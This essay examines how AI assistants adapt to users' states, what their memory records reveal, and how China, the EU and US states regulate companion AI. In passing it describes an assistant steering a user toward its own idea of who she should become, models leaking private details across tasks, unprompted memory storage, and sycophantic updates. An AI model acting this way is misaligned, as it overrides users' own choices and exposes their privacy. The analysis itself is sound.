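If the accountant asks for a finished schedule and the assistant makes her attempt three rows first, she may fairly call that paternalistic. Under the opposing standard, set out in a model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), an assistant should make the risks clear and then respect the user's choice, because users have to live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours AI that supports human flourishing, concedes that it is unclear whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing.

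Pettigrew distinguishes means paternalism, which overrides how people pursue their own goals, from ends paternalism, which overrides the goals themselves. While the accountant still wants to learn, the assistant overrides only her means when it makes her try three rows. Once she has dropped that goal, the same behaviour imposes it on her. A developer therefore can't tell which kind of paternalism it is without knowing what she now wants and why.

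One reply is that the user can consent in advance. Carroll and colleagues connect this to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on people who impose rules on themselves and ask others to enforce them. In week 1, the accountant could tell the assistant to make her try the first rows, except before a deadline, and to wait a day before accepting any cancellation of this rule. The delay would keep her from dropping the rule on a tired evening, but she could still cancel it the next day. It wouldn't protect her from gradual change, since if she had grown content to delegate, she would confirm the cancellation the next morning. Still, a cancellation she confirms after a day is better evidence that she has changed her mind than a request made at eleven at night.

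Advance consent also requires people to judge a future they haven't experienced. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change what a person values in ways they can't fully assess beforehand. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) tested conversations with AI-generated future selves and found that a balanced presentation of several paths made people engage more with a decision without steering them towards one option. A simple simulation could show the accountant a week's work as someone who builds models and as someone who commissions them. It would not be a prediction, though, and whoever writes the two characters would have another chance to influence her.

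A second reply is that the assistant is only following the user's stated aims. This reply is strong when the aim is recent but weakens as the aim gets older. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow changes that reflect a user's considered judgement and may disregard others, but accepts that developers still lack good methods for telling them apart. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that learning only from past preferences gives a person's future selves no weight. In its simulations, people were worse off when the system anchored more strongly to the past, and it suggests rapid updating as a partial remedy. In the ten-session example, however, a system that updated rapidly would record the delegator's new taste after one session and treat it as settled. The assistant could instead remind the accountant in week 30 that she had wanted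 to learn this and ask whether she still does, so that she makes the decision herself instead of drifting into it.

Reversible choices lower the stakes further. Jo and colleagues want users to be able to go back a stage when the system has misjudged them. An assistant that starts with hints can keep the finished schedule one click away, which works well for a user who decides they just want the schedule. Switching back to hints after relying on finished schedules is harder. A setting can restore the hints, but it can't restore a skill that has faded or the wish to have it, and someone who no longer wants to learn has no reason to change the setting.

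Defenders of adaptation also reply that an assistant that never adapts still shapes its users. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Evidently, a system can change people in ways nobody intended. An assistant that gives every user finished work would turn the learner into a delegator even if nobody planned it.

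This shows that developers are responsible for the effects of a default, but it doesn't show that an assistant may steer each user individually. A default treats everyone alike, and outsiders can study its effects. When an assistant steers one accountant toward its own estimate of who she should become, she may be the only person who could notice, and the assistant is changing the judgement she would use to notice it.

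## What does a record of a user's state reveal about them?

An assistant needs some record of the months when the accountant still built models to notice that she has stopped. Her preference profile lists things like a liking for worked examples, and contains little that she would mind a colleague reading. A history of her state would show the evenings when she was confused, the valuation she was sure of and got wrong, and the month when she began forwarding finished work. She never told the assistant most of this, and she might not want her manager to see it.

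### What ChatGPT stored

The best evidence of what assistants store comes from users who donated their data. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 80 regular ChatGPT users used their right of access under European data protection law to get their full histories, then gave them to researchers. The histories record each memory update, so the researchers could match 2,050 memories with the messages that led to them. They searched those messages for words such as "remember" and "save" and found an explicit request in only 4% of cases, which meant ChatGPT had saved the other 96% unprompted.

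GPT-4o then labelled the memories using the law's definitions. It identified personal data, such as names, in 28% of them and special-category data, which includes health, religion and political views, in 7%. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one memory containing special-category data. The labels are rough, since they matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories.

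ChatGPT mostly recorded lasting wishes and plans, and only about 7% of the memories described emotions. A system that tracked distress or confusion would add many entries of a kind ChatGPT rarely stored.

The researchers describe 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure measures shared words, so it can include memories that misrepresent what the user meant. For example, "Give me bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana." In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories, either directly or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that it couldn't see. Earlier memories also counted as evidence, so a mistaken memory could be used to support a later one.

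### Health details

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 179,057 conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model found personal health information in 21% of the conversations. Much of it was mild, such as an age given with a question about diet, but 3.6% of conversations carried a high risk, for instance because they named a clinic or a stigmatised condition.

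The results for memories are less clear. The model classed 41% of 7,051 memory records as health disclosures, yet gave 82% of all records the score that means they contain no personal health data. At least 1,608 records must have received both labels, so 18% is probably a safer estimate than 41% of the share that disclose health information.

Zaman and Hoque also conclude that memory selectively turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. Their examples show that this happens, as when a question about a cough becomes a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". But high-risk entries were no more common in memories than in conversations, and symptoms made up only 4% of the health disclosures in memories, compared with 16% in conversations. The counts therefore don't show that the most sensitive facts are more likely to be stored.

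OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless a user asks. Both studies found health details in memory, although users had explicitly asked it to save fewer than 5% of all entries.

### If someone else obtains the record

In an hour, a thief or a lawyer with a court order would learn more from the memories an AI system has saved about someone than from that person's chats, because the system has already picked out the facts that matter. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Kiran Garimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 people, apparently the same donors whose memories Zaman and Hoque studied. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference or a project. But two contained login credentials, and more than a quarter of the users had memories that identified other people, such as their children or coworkers.

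Facts that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. A city, an employer and a spouse's first name may be enough to find a person online. Among 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated the risk of identification as medium for 83% and high for 2.3%.

GPT-5 also judged that 46 of the 577 depended on ChatGPT for mental-health support. Garimella says the results of this quick analysis still need checking, so they can't show how common dependence is. But they suggest that anyone with a copy of the notes could try to infer dependence from them, even though nobody designed the notes to record it.

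These studies measure what a breach or a legal demand would expose, but they don't document an actual case of either. Deleting records reduces that exposure only if users do it thoroughly. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it, and the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

### How the provider could use it

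Garimella points out that memories contain much of what an advertiser would want to know, such as who is managing debt or trying to get pregnant, but gives no evidence that OpenAI uses them for advertising. OpenAI does say it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. By default, it doesn't train on content from business accounts.

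A record of how much a user depends on an AI assistant would have a commercial value that a record of their tastes lacks. Someone who can't do their job without the assistant is unlikely to cancel when the price goes up, so a company that scored users' dependence would know which subscribers it could charge more. The company could also use the scores to identify users who need help.

### The right fact in the wrong place

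Many privacy researchers use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which says that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting where the person disclosed it. Under this theory, the assistant can appropriately use information about the accountant's confusion over loan interest in a session with her, but not in an email it drafts to her manager.

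Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested whether models respect such norms. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each and asked models to write messages for them. A letter to a financial adviser, for instance, should mention income but not high blood pressure. If a model has a chance p of revealing a detail in any one message, the chance that it does so at least once in n messages is:

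1 − (1 − p)^n

A 2% chance of a leak per message becomes a 55% chance of at least one leak after 40 messages. GPT-5's leaks also accumulated. It had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40, or 25.1% when it wrote five versions of each message. Qwen-3 32B had the highest figure of any model, at 69%. GPT-4o leaked less (14.8%), but its messages included only 44% of the details they needed. Instructions to protect privacy made models share either everything or nothing.

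Newer models still leak private details. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.6 model on 729 writing tasks with five memory systems. It revealed at least one private detail in 58% to 72% of the tasks, compared with 3% without memory. The researchers then added a filter to one system that passed on sensitive memories only when the task clearly needed them. This cut the share of tasks with a leak from 58% to 32%, while the share of helpful answers fell from 75% to 70%.

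*CI-Work*, which simulates office tasks, found violation rates of 16% to 51%, and assistants that did the work better often leaked more information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its ability to judge which memories to use for a task. A developer who trains an assistant to be more attentive to tired users would therefore need to retest whether it uses and shares information appropriately.

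Irrelevant memories can also affect the answers a user receives. Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of 53% on questions about one part of a user's life when the model had irrelevant memories from another. As in their flattery test, described earlier, they had selected cases that made models fail.

A reply can reveal a memory without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests whether an observer can tell from a routine reply that a particular memory was in the model's input. Adapting to a user's state could make this easier, because the adaptation is meant to change the reply. If the accountant forwards an explanation that the assistant broke into unusually small steps, her manager may guess that it was adapting to signs that she was struggling.

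### Wrong inferences

In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of memories with a profile that a background process writes and revises. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of "You're going to Singapore in July", which becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, but OpenAI says the summary may leave things out.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* explains that users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption about them can affect every later answer and is much harder to see. Suppose the accountant asks about loan interest three times because the explanations are bad, and the profile records that she struggles with numbers. She would get simpler answers from then on and might never learn why. Researchers may also have trouble finding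 such errors, since ChatGPT's data exports no longer appear to include memory entries, according to Zaman and Hoque.

Assistants often fail to correct their memory when asked. In tests by Goel and colleagues, the best of five systems carried out 47% of requests to delete a fact. Three deleted nothing, partly because the researchers' set-up gave some of them no way to act on a request in ordinary language. No system carried out more than 4% of requests to change a fact, though this test also required updating any other facts that depended on the changed one. Even the best system's successful deletions only hid the memory from searches and left it in a log.

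### What each adaptation needs to know

The accountant doesn't have to accept all of these risks to get some of the benefits.

| Adaptation | Data it needs | How long it must last | What it could tell her manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers and retail examples | A note she wrote or approved | Until she changes it | Very little |
| One step at a time when she is overloaded | Pauses and reworded questions in this session | Until the session ends | That she had a bad evening |
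| A warning when she is too sure of herself | Her answers, how sure she was, and the correct answers | Several weeks | Which mistakes she makes at work |
| Noticing that she no longer builds schedules | Who did which part of each schedule | Several months | That she may be unable to do part of her job |

The first two adaptations hardly need a permanent record, but the last two do, and errors in their records would be the most damaging.

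### Ways to keep less

A system could estimate the user's state on the user's own device. Zaman and Hoque recommend, but did not test, small models that would mask health details in a message, or mark it as not to be stored, before it leaves the device. This looks feasible for load, because a laptop can easily count words and time pauses. If a large model is to answer the question, the question still has to reach the provider's servers, along with any instruction to keep the answer short. The device may not be private either. If the accountant uses a work laptop, the record would be on a machine that her employer controls.

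Rewording a message can hide who it is about. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* trained models to turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. But the rewording also removes the sign that the user is struggling, which a system that tracks states is supposed to notice.

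A developer could also keep a score and delete the conversation behind it. OpenAI is testing a related design for business customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns of misuse across interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined signal without the prompts or replies. But nobody can check a score later if the conversation is gone. The dependency index described earlier would have rated the accountant at zero in month eight, and a developer who discovered that flaw after deleting the conversations could not recalculate her score.

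Rules about what to store can also exclude facts that should be kept. When Goel and colleagues had a language model enforce instructions such as not to keep health information, it kept out at least 84% of the forbidden facts but lost about 16% of the permitted ones. With expiry dates, no one has to judge each fact, but useful entries are removed along with harmful ones.

A profile that users can see and edit helps them correct wrong inferences, provided it shows those inferences and edits take effect. It may be unpleasant to read. The accountant could also delete a correct note that she is losing a skill, to get her finished schedules back. Letting her do so would protect her privacy but make the system's estimate less accurate.

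A provider can keep safety information separate from the rest of what it records about a user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. In its own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

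The notes don't cover dependence, and extending them to do so would be a big step because the company would have to keep them for months. Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't turn off such safety uses. Users also have to trust the company to keep the two systems separate, since they can't check this themselves.

### Why some record has to last

Suppose the accountant builds 90% of each schedule herself in week 1, and her share falls by three points a week until it reaches 3% in week 30. If a system deletes everything after four weeks, its records never show a drop of more than about 12 points, which one busy month could cause. OpenAI makes a similar point about misuse, telling Axios that it needs some context over time to detect risks.

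The record can still be very small. One number a week would show the decline without including anything she wrote, and two measurements several months apart might be enough. Removing the transcripts would keep the rest private, but those two numbers would still reveal the decline, which is the fact she would most want to keep from her employer.

She could keep the record herself. If she saved the first schedule she built alone, she could build another every few months with the assistant switched off and compare it with the first. The provider would then not have to store anything about her skill. This depends on her choosing to take the test, and by month eight she may prefer not to know the result.

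## What do laws and AI companies now require?

The country and the product's legal classification determine whether a provider must keep, may keep or should avoid keeping a record of a user's dependence. China requires companion services to respond when a user becomes too dependent. The European Union restricts what systems may infer about people, while US states mostly require chatbots to handle suicide risk and protect children. None of these laws requires a work assistant to notice that the accountant can no longer build a loan schedule.

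### China's rules for companion services

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking in order to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The full text appears in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Four of its articles deal directly with a user's state:

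- Article 8 bans excessive pandering that makes users emotionally dependent or addicted and damages their real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads them into unreasonable decisions against their interests.
- Article 10 forbids providers to make dependence, control of a user's psychology or the replacement of social contact an aim of the service.
- Article 13 requires calming replies and encouragement to seek help when a provider finds a user in extreme distress. If the user's life is clearly at risk, the provider must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact.
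- Article 18 requires a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. Everyone also gets a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use.

The ban on pandering is close to a law against sycophancy, but translations differ on how much it prohibits. The Japanese version describes a single offence, in which pandering leads to dependence and harms relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists pandering, inducing dependence and undermining relationships as separate offences. Under the second reading, an update like the one that made GPT-4o flattering in April 2025 might break the rule even if nobody became dependent.

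The Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. They therefore don't cover the accountant's assistant while it only helps with spreadsheets, however much she depends on it. The Measures probably don't apply to foreign providers either, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

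### What changed from the draft

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft that went further (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). It required providers to be able to recognise a user's state, and to assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence while protecting privacy.

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| The user's state | Assess emotions and dependence, and intervene in extreme cases | Identify safety risks, and respond to extreme distress or signs of dependence |
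| A user who announces a suicide attempt | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider alerts a contact | The provider intervenes and alerts a contact |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Two hours of continuous use | A reminder to pause | A reminder to watch the time |
| Fines under the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

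A provider could read the final text as a duty to act only on what it happens to notice, but Article 10 also requires it to be able to warn of excessive dependence, which is hard to do without looking for it. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), an article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, reports that Zheng Qinghua of the Chinese Academy of Engineering reads the Measures as requiring mechanisms to recognise a user's state. The revision seems to have removed an explicit duty to assess every user but kept the need for some kind of detection.

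The other changes address practical objections. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, cite legal scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private. They also expected regulators to soften the consent rule, because almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on user conversations.

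Regulators have few direct ways to check whether a provider handles dependence well. Large services must file a safety assessment covering eight areas. Dependence isn't one of them, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, and appears only indirectly, for example through data on how long people use the service. Usage time is a poor measure of dependence, since the young adults who called themselves dependent in the survey described earlier didn't clearly have longer sessions than the others. The two-hour reminder would also never reach someone who opens a companion app thirty times a day for five minutes each time.

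### The first weeks in China

The biggest platforms responded by closing the features most likely to fall under the rules, while keeping their general assistants online. Tencent's Yuanbao withdrew its custom AI characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on 15 July. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen around 166 million, according to Just Security.

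Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, explained the closures in 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a report by the video service of the *Southern Metropolis Daily*. Zhang said that a character built as a tool could acquire an emotional memory and gradually become a companion, and that the platforms had too many characters to check each one, so they shut them all down.

The Measures require notice before a service ends but set no minimum period, and some users had less than two weeks to prepare. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). The Measures were meant to prevent dependence, but they caused users who were already attached the kind of distress that Replika's users had described in 2023. ByteDance directed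 its users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which specialises in AI characters, so some of them may have moved their attachment there.

Smaller apps were slower to comply. After the Measures took effect, reporters for 南都N视频 found an app that had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that on 20 July the internet regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, which also targets such characters. Some widely reported action came before the Measures and so doesn't show how they work. For example, regulators in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe taken down in May, after the same outlet exposed it.

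These early steps concern age checks and sexual content, which an inspector can see by opening the app. Zhang thinks the hardest part of the new rules is deciding when to intervene. There is no numerical standard yet for when a service is inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires a human to step in. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, quoted in Economic Information Daily, also wants supporting standards.

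### Does EU law forbid reading a user's state?

The EU's AI Act has no comparable duty to look for dependence. According to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, chatbot providers must disclose that their products aren't human from 2 August 2026. The Act's closest rules on adaptation are three bans in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025.

One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. Tiredness and overconfidence aren't on that list. An assistant that waited for the accountant's worst evening to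 sell her a more expensive subscription would probably escape the second ban, and it might escape the first because the cost could be too small to count as significant harm.

The third ban forbids AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't say which signals count. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit it to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, the voice or the way someone types. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but on their reading an employer's assistant would face different rules for different signals:

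| Signal from the accountant at work | What the system infers | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The words she writes | She is frustrated | Probably not |
| The rhythm of her typing | She is frustrated | Probably |
| Her voice | She is angry | Probably |
| Her eyelids on camera | She is tired | Probably not, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
| Skin conductance or brain signals | She is overloaded | Unclear |

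It is unclear whether the Act treats cognitive load as an emotion, because its examples of emotions, which include anger, shame and satisfaction, don't mention it. A system that estimates only how many ideas the accountant is holding in mind might be lawful. But the standard workload questionnaire also measures frustration, so a detector trained to predict its total score would partly infer an emotion. An employer couldn't easily rely on the health and safety exception, which under the guidelines doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a mistake could cost far more than under China's Measures.

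The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whichever signal the system uses. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their health, behaviour or performance at work. A weekly figure for how much of each schedule the accountant built herself would fit that definition. The GDPR doesn't ban profiling in general, but the company needs a lawful basis for it, must tell her about it and may keep only the data it needs for that purpose. She can also demand a copy of her data.

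Health data need stronger grounds, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that lets someone deduce a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself. A note that a user "becomes distressed when the chatbot is unavailable" could therefore well be health data, while "prefers short answers" is ordinary personal data. If the accountant's employer provides the assistant, her consent may be a weak legal basis, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse.

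The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Giving a user a shorter explanation would hardly qualify, but automatically locking them out of a paid account because the system classified them as dependent might.

### California and the other states

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, they must remind known minors to take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Singer and Sheehan contrast this reliance on lawsuits with China's approach, in which officials prescribe the safeguards and check them. Like the Chinese rules, SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer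 service or productivity.

New York's law requires operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. It defines a companion partly as a system that retains information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences in order to personalise the conversation and keep it going. To meet the definition, a system must also ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters, so memory alone isn't enough. But an assistant that remembered the accountant's bad week and asked how she was coping would be closer to the definition than one that forgot it.

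Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are the most relevant state laws of 2026. According to Just Security, they focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. They also protect minors from specific tactics, such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. Adults get no general protection against services designed to make them dependent. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain their companion products, but nearly a year later it had issued no rule and taken no enforcement action.

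Just Security argues that the United States should treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, for users of all ages, and build protection into product design. It concedes that what is harmless comfort for one person can be dependency for another. A ban on designing for dependence could still work, because investigators could examine a company's targets, experiments and internal messages. A duty to identify each dependent user would be much harder to justify, since the available measures are poor at detecting dependence in individuals.

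### Detecting without profiling

A provider must work out which users are dependent before it can warn them, and that requires keeping the kind of profile that privacy law is meant to limit. China's Measures require providers to identify risks "on the premise" of protecting privacy, but don't specify how to do both.

Article 16 lets users copy and delete their chat histories. Someone who deletes them every month removes the evidence of a growing attachment, and a provider that kept a dependence score afterward would defeat much of the purpose of the deletion. The same article bars training on sensitive personal information without separate consent. But developers would most like to improve their detectors using conversations with people in crisis, who are in a poor position to consider a consent form.

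Emergency contacts also create a privacy risk, because the provider has to know who the user is and how to reach the contact. 钟 found that adult users of apps such as EVE and MoMood now have to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. A breach could therefore connect years of intimate conversation to a named person and their family.

Better protection can mean collecting even more intrusive data. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures' test of who is vulnerable as too narrow and propose adding mental condition. This could help an isolated 40-year-old whom rules for children and the elderly overlook, but it would also give companion apps a reason to record which of their users are mentally ill.

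Laws within one country can also differ on whether AI should detect a person's mental state. New York requires AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts, but a 2025 Illinois law forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. The two laws cover different services, so a company can obey both, but it would have to include this kind of detection in a companion and disable it in a product for therapists.

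Regulation may even discourage ordinary work tools from adapting. While the Chinese rules were still in draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a test for when a conversation counts as emotional interaction, which Singer and Sheehan describe. At least two of these statements would have to be true:

- The system is actively recognising emotions.
- What it recognises changes its replies.
- It writes in a structured, empathetic style.

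An assistant that noticed the accountant's frustration and gave her one step at a time would meet the test even if it expressed no sympathy, while one that sounded warm but ignored her state would not. The final Measures require the interaction to be continuing and did not adopt this test in their text, but a standard based on it would give developers of work tools a good reason not to make them adapt to users' emotions.

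### What the companies say they want

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had historically specified "a single ideal model behavior for all of our users", which is the uniform policy described at the start. It then added protections for people it knew to be under 18, so age became an official reason to treat users differently.

Since October 2025, the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has included a section on respecting users' ties to the real world. Under that section, the assistant should avoid language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on it. Under Claude's constitution, Claude may give emotional support but should show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Claude should also be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because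 they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion.

Both documents apply more widely than most laws, covering general assistants and adults. They also leave more to judgement, since neither sets a threshold for dependence or a time limit, and each relies mainly on a model to recognise the problem during a conversation. The constitution's test is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. This could cover the accountant's fading skill, which OpenAI's section on emotional reliance wouldn't. But unlike SB 243, neither document gives users a right to sue over a breach, and outsiders can't easily tell how often the models follow them.

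OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might give a crisis hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but, after many messages, offer an answer that broke its rules. This happens because parts of the safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. The protection was therefore weakest for the people who talked longest, who are also the most likely to have come to rely on the chatbot. The company said it was strengthening these safeguards and researching ways to recognise risk across conversations. The safety summaries described in the previous section carry out part of that plan.

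OpenAI also said it was exploring an option that would let ChatGPT, in severe cases, reach a contact the user had chosen. The user would decide beforehand whether ChatGPT may tell anyone. China's Measures make the emergency contact part of registration and require the provider to use it.

### Switching models and guessing ages

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different one. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering their emotional messages. Many objected that they were adults who had paid for a particular model, that OpenAI had not asked them first, and that harmless messages could trigger the switch. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT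 would name the active model if a user asked.

OpenAI had a reason to prefer the newer models, having reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. But many of the people who noticed the switch said they weren't in an emergency. Such false alarms are hard to avoid when the condition being detected is rare. For someone attached to GPT-4o, a sudden change of voice after a sad message could feel like a rebuff. A visible notice with a way to decline would have addressed much of the objection, at least outside emergencies.

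Since January 2026, ChatGPT has also estimated whether a user is under 18, using signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active and patterns of use over time. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the settings for teenagers, which an adult can undo by proving their age, for example with a selfie. Those settings reduce exposure to content such as romantic roleplay and depictions of self-harm, and OpenAI may notify a linked parent in cases of acute distress, according to Just Security.

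Chinese companion apps require identity documents from adults at sign-up, whereas OpenAI estimates every user's age from their habits and asks for proof only when it doubts that someone is an adult. OpenAI's approach spares most adults from handing over documents, but it profiles every user, including people who never needed the protections meant for minors.

### Who should set the bounds?

In 2023, before most of these rules existed, Kirk and colleagues proposed dividing authority over personalised models into three tiers. They worried that developers and a small group of paid raters, typically fewer than 100, were deciding what counted as good model behaviour for everyone. Personalisation would give users some of that power, within limits set by the tiers above them.

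| Tier | Who decides | Kind of rule | Example for the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | National or international authorities | Fixed restrictions that nobody below can remove | Her employer may not infer her emotions from her voice |
| Two | The company that provides the model | Optional restrictions or requirements | The assistant should not encourage emotional reliance |
| Three | The user | Requirements tailored to one person | Give hints before a finished schedule |

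The current arrangement looks similar to the proposal on paper. Legislatures have set some outer limits, companies have published their own rules, and users can adjust tone, memory and instructions. Anthropic's constitution adds a layer that the proposal did not treat separately: businesses that build products on the model. These businesses can limit what their users may change. For an accountant at a firm, that layer may matter more than the other three.

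In practice, a rule in one tier can remove choices in another. Chinese platforms closed features that the Measures would have let them keep for adults, because closing them was cheaper than checking them. A tier-one rule about dependence therefore removed tier-three choices it had not prohibited. The fixed restrictions also vary by place. A companion that encourages an adult to become dependent breaks the law in Shanghai, but in Los Angeles the same design might not break any rule aimed at companions.

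The proposal also assumes that the user's tier consists of preferences learned from their own feedback. Model switching and age prediction instead depend on the company's estimate of the user's state or age, which it uses to override a choice in tier three. If the estimate is wrong, the user needs a way to find out and contest it. China's Measures provide a complaints channel for people mistaken for minors, and ChatGPT lets adults prove their age. Someone wrongly judged to be distressed or dependent has no document that would prove otherwise.
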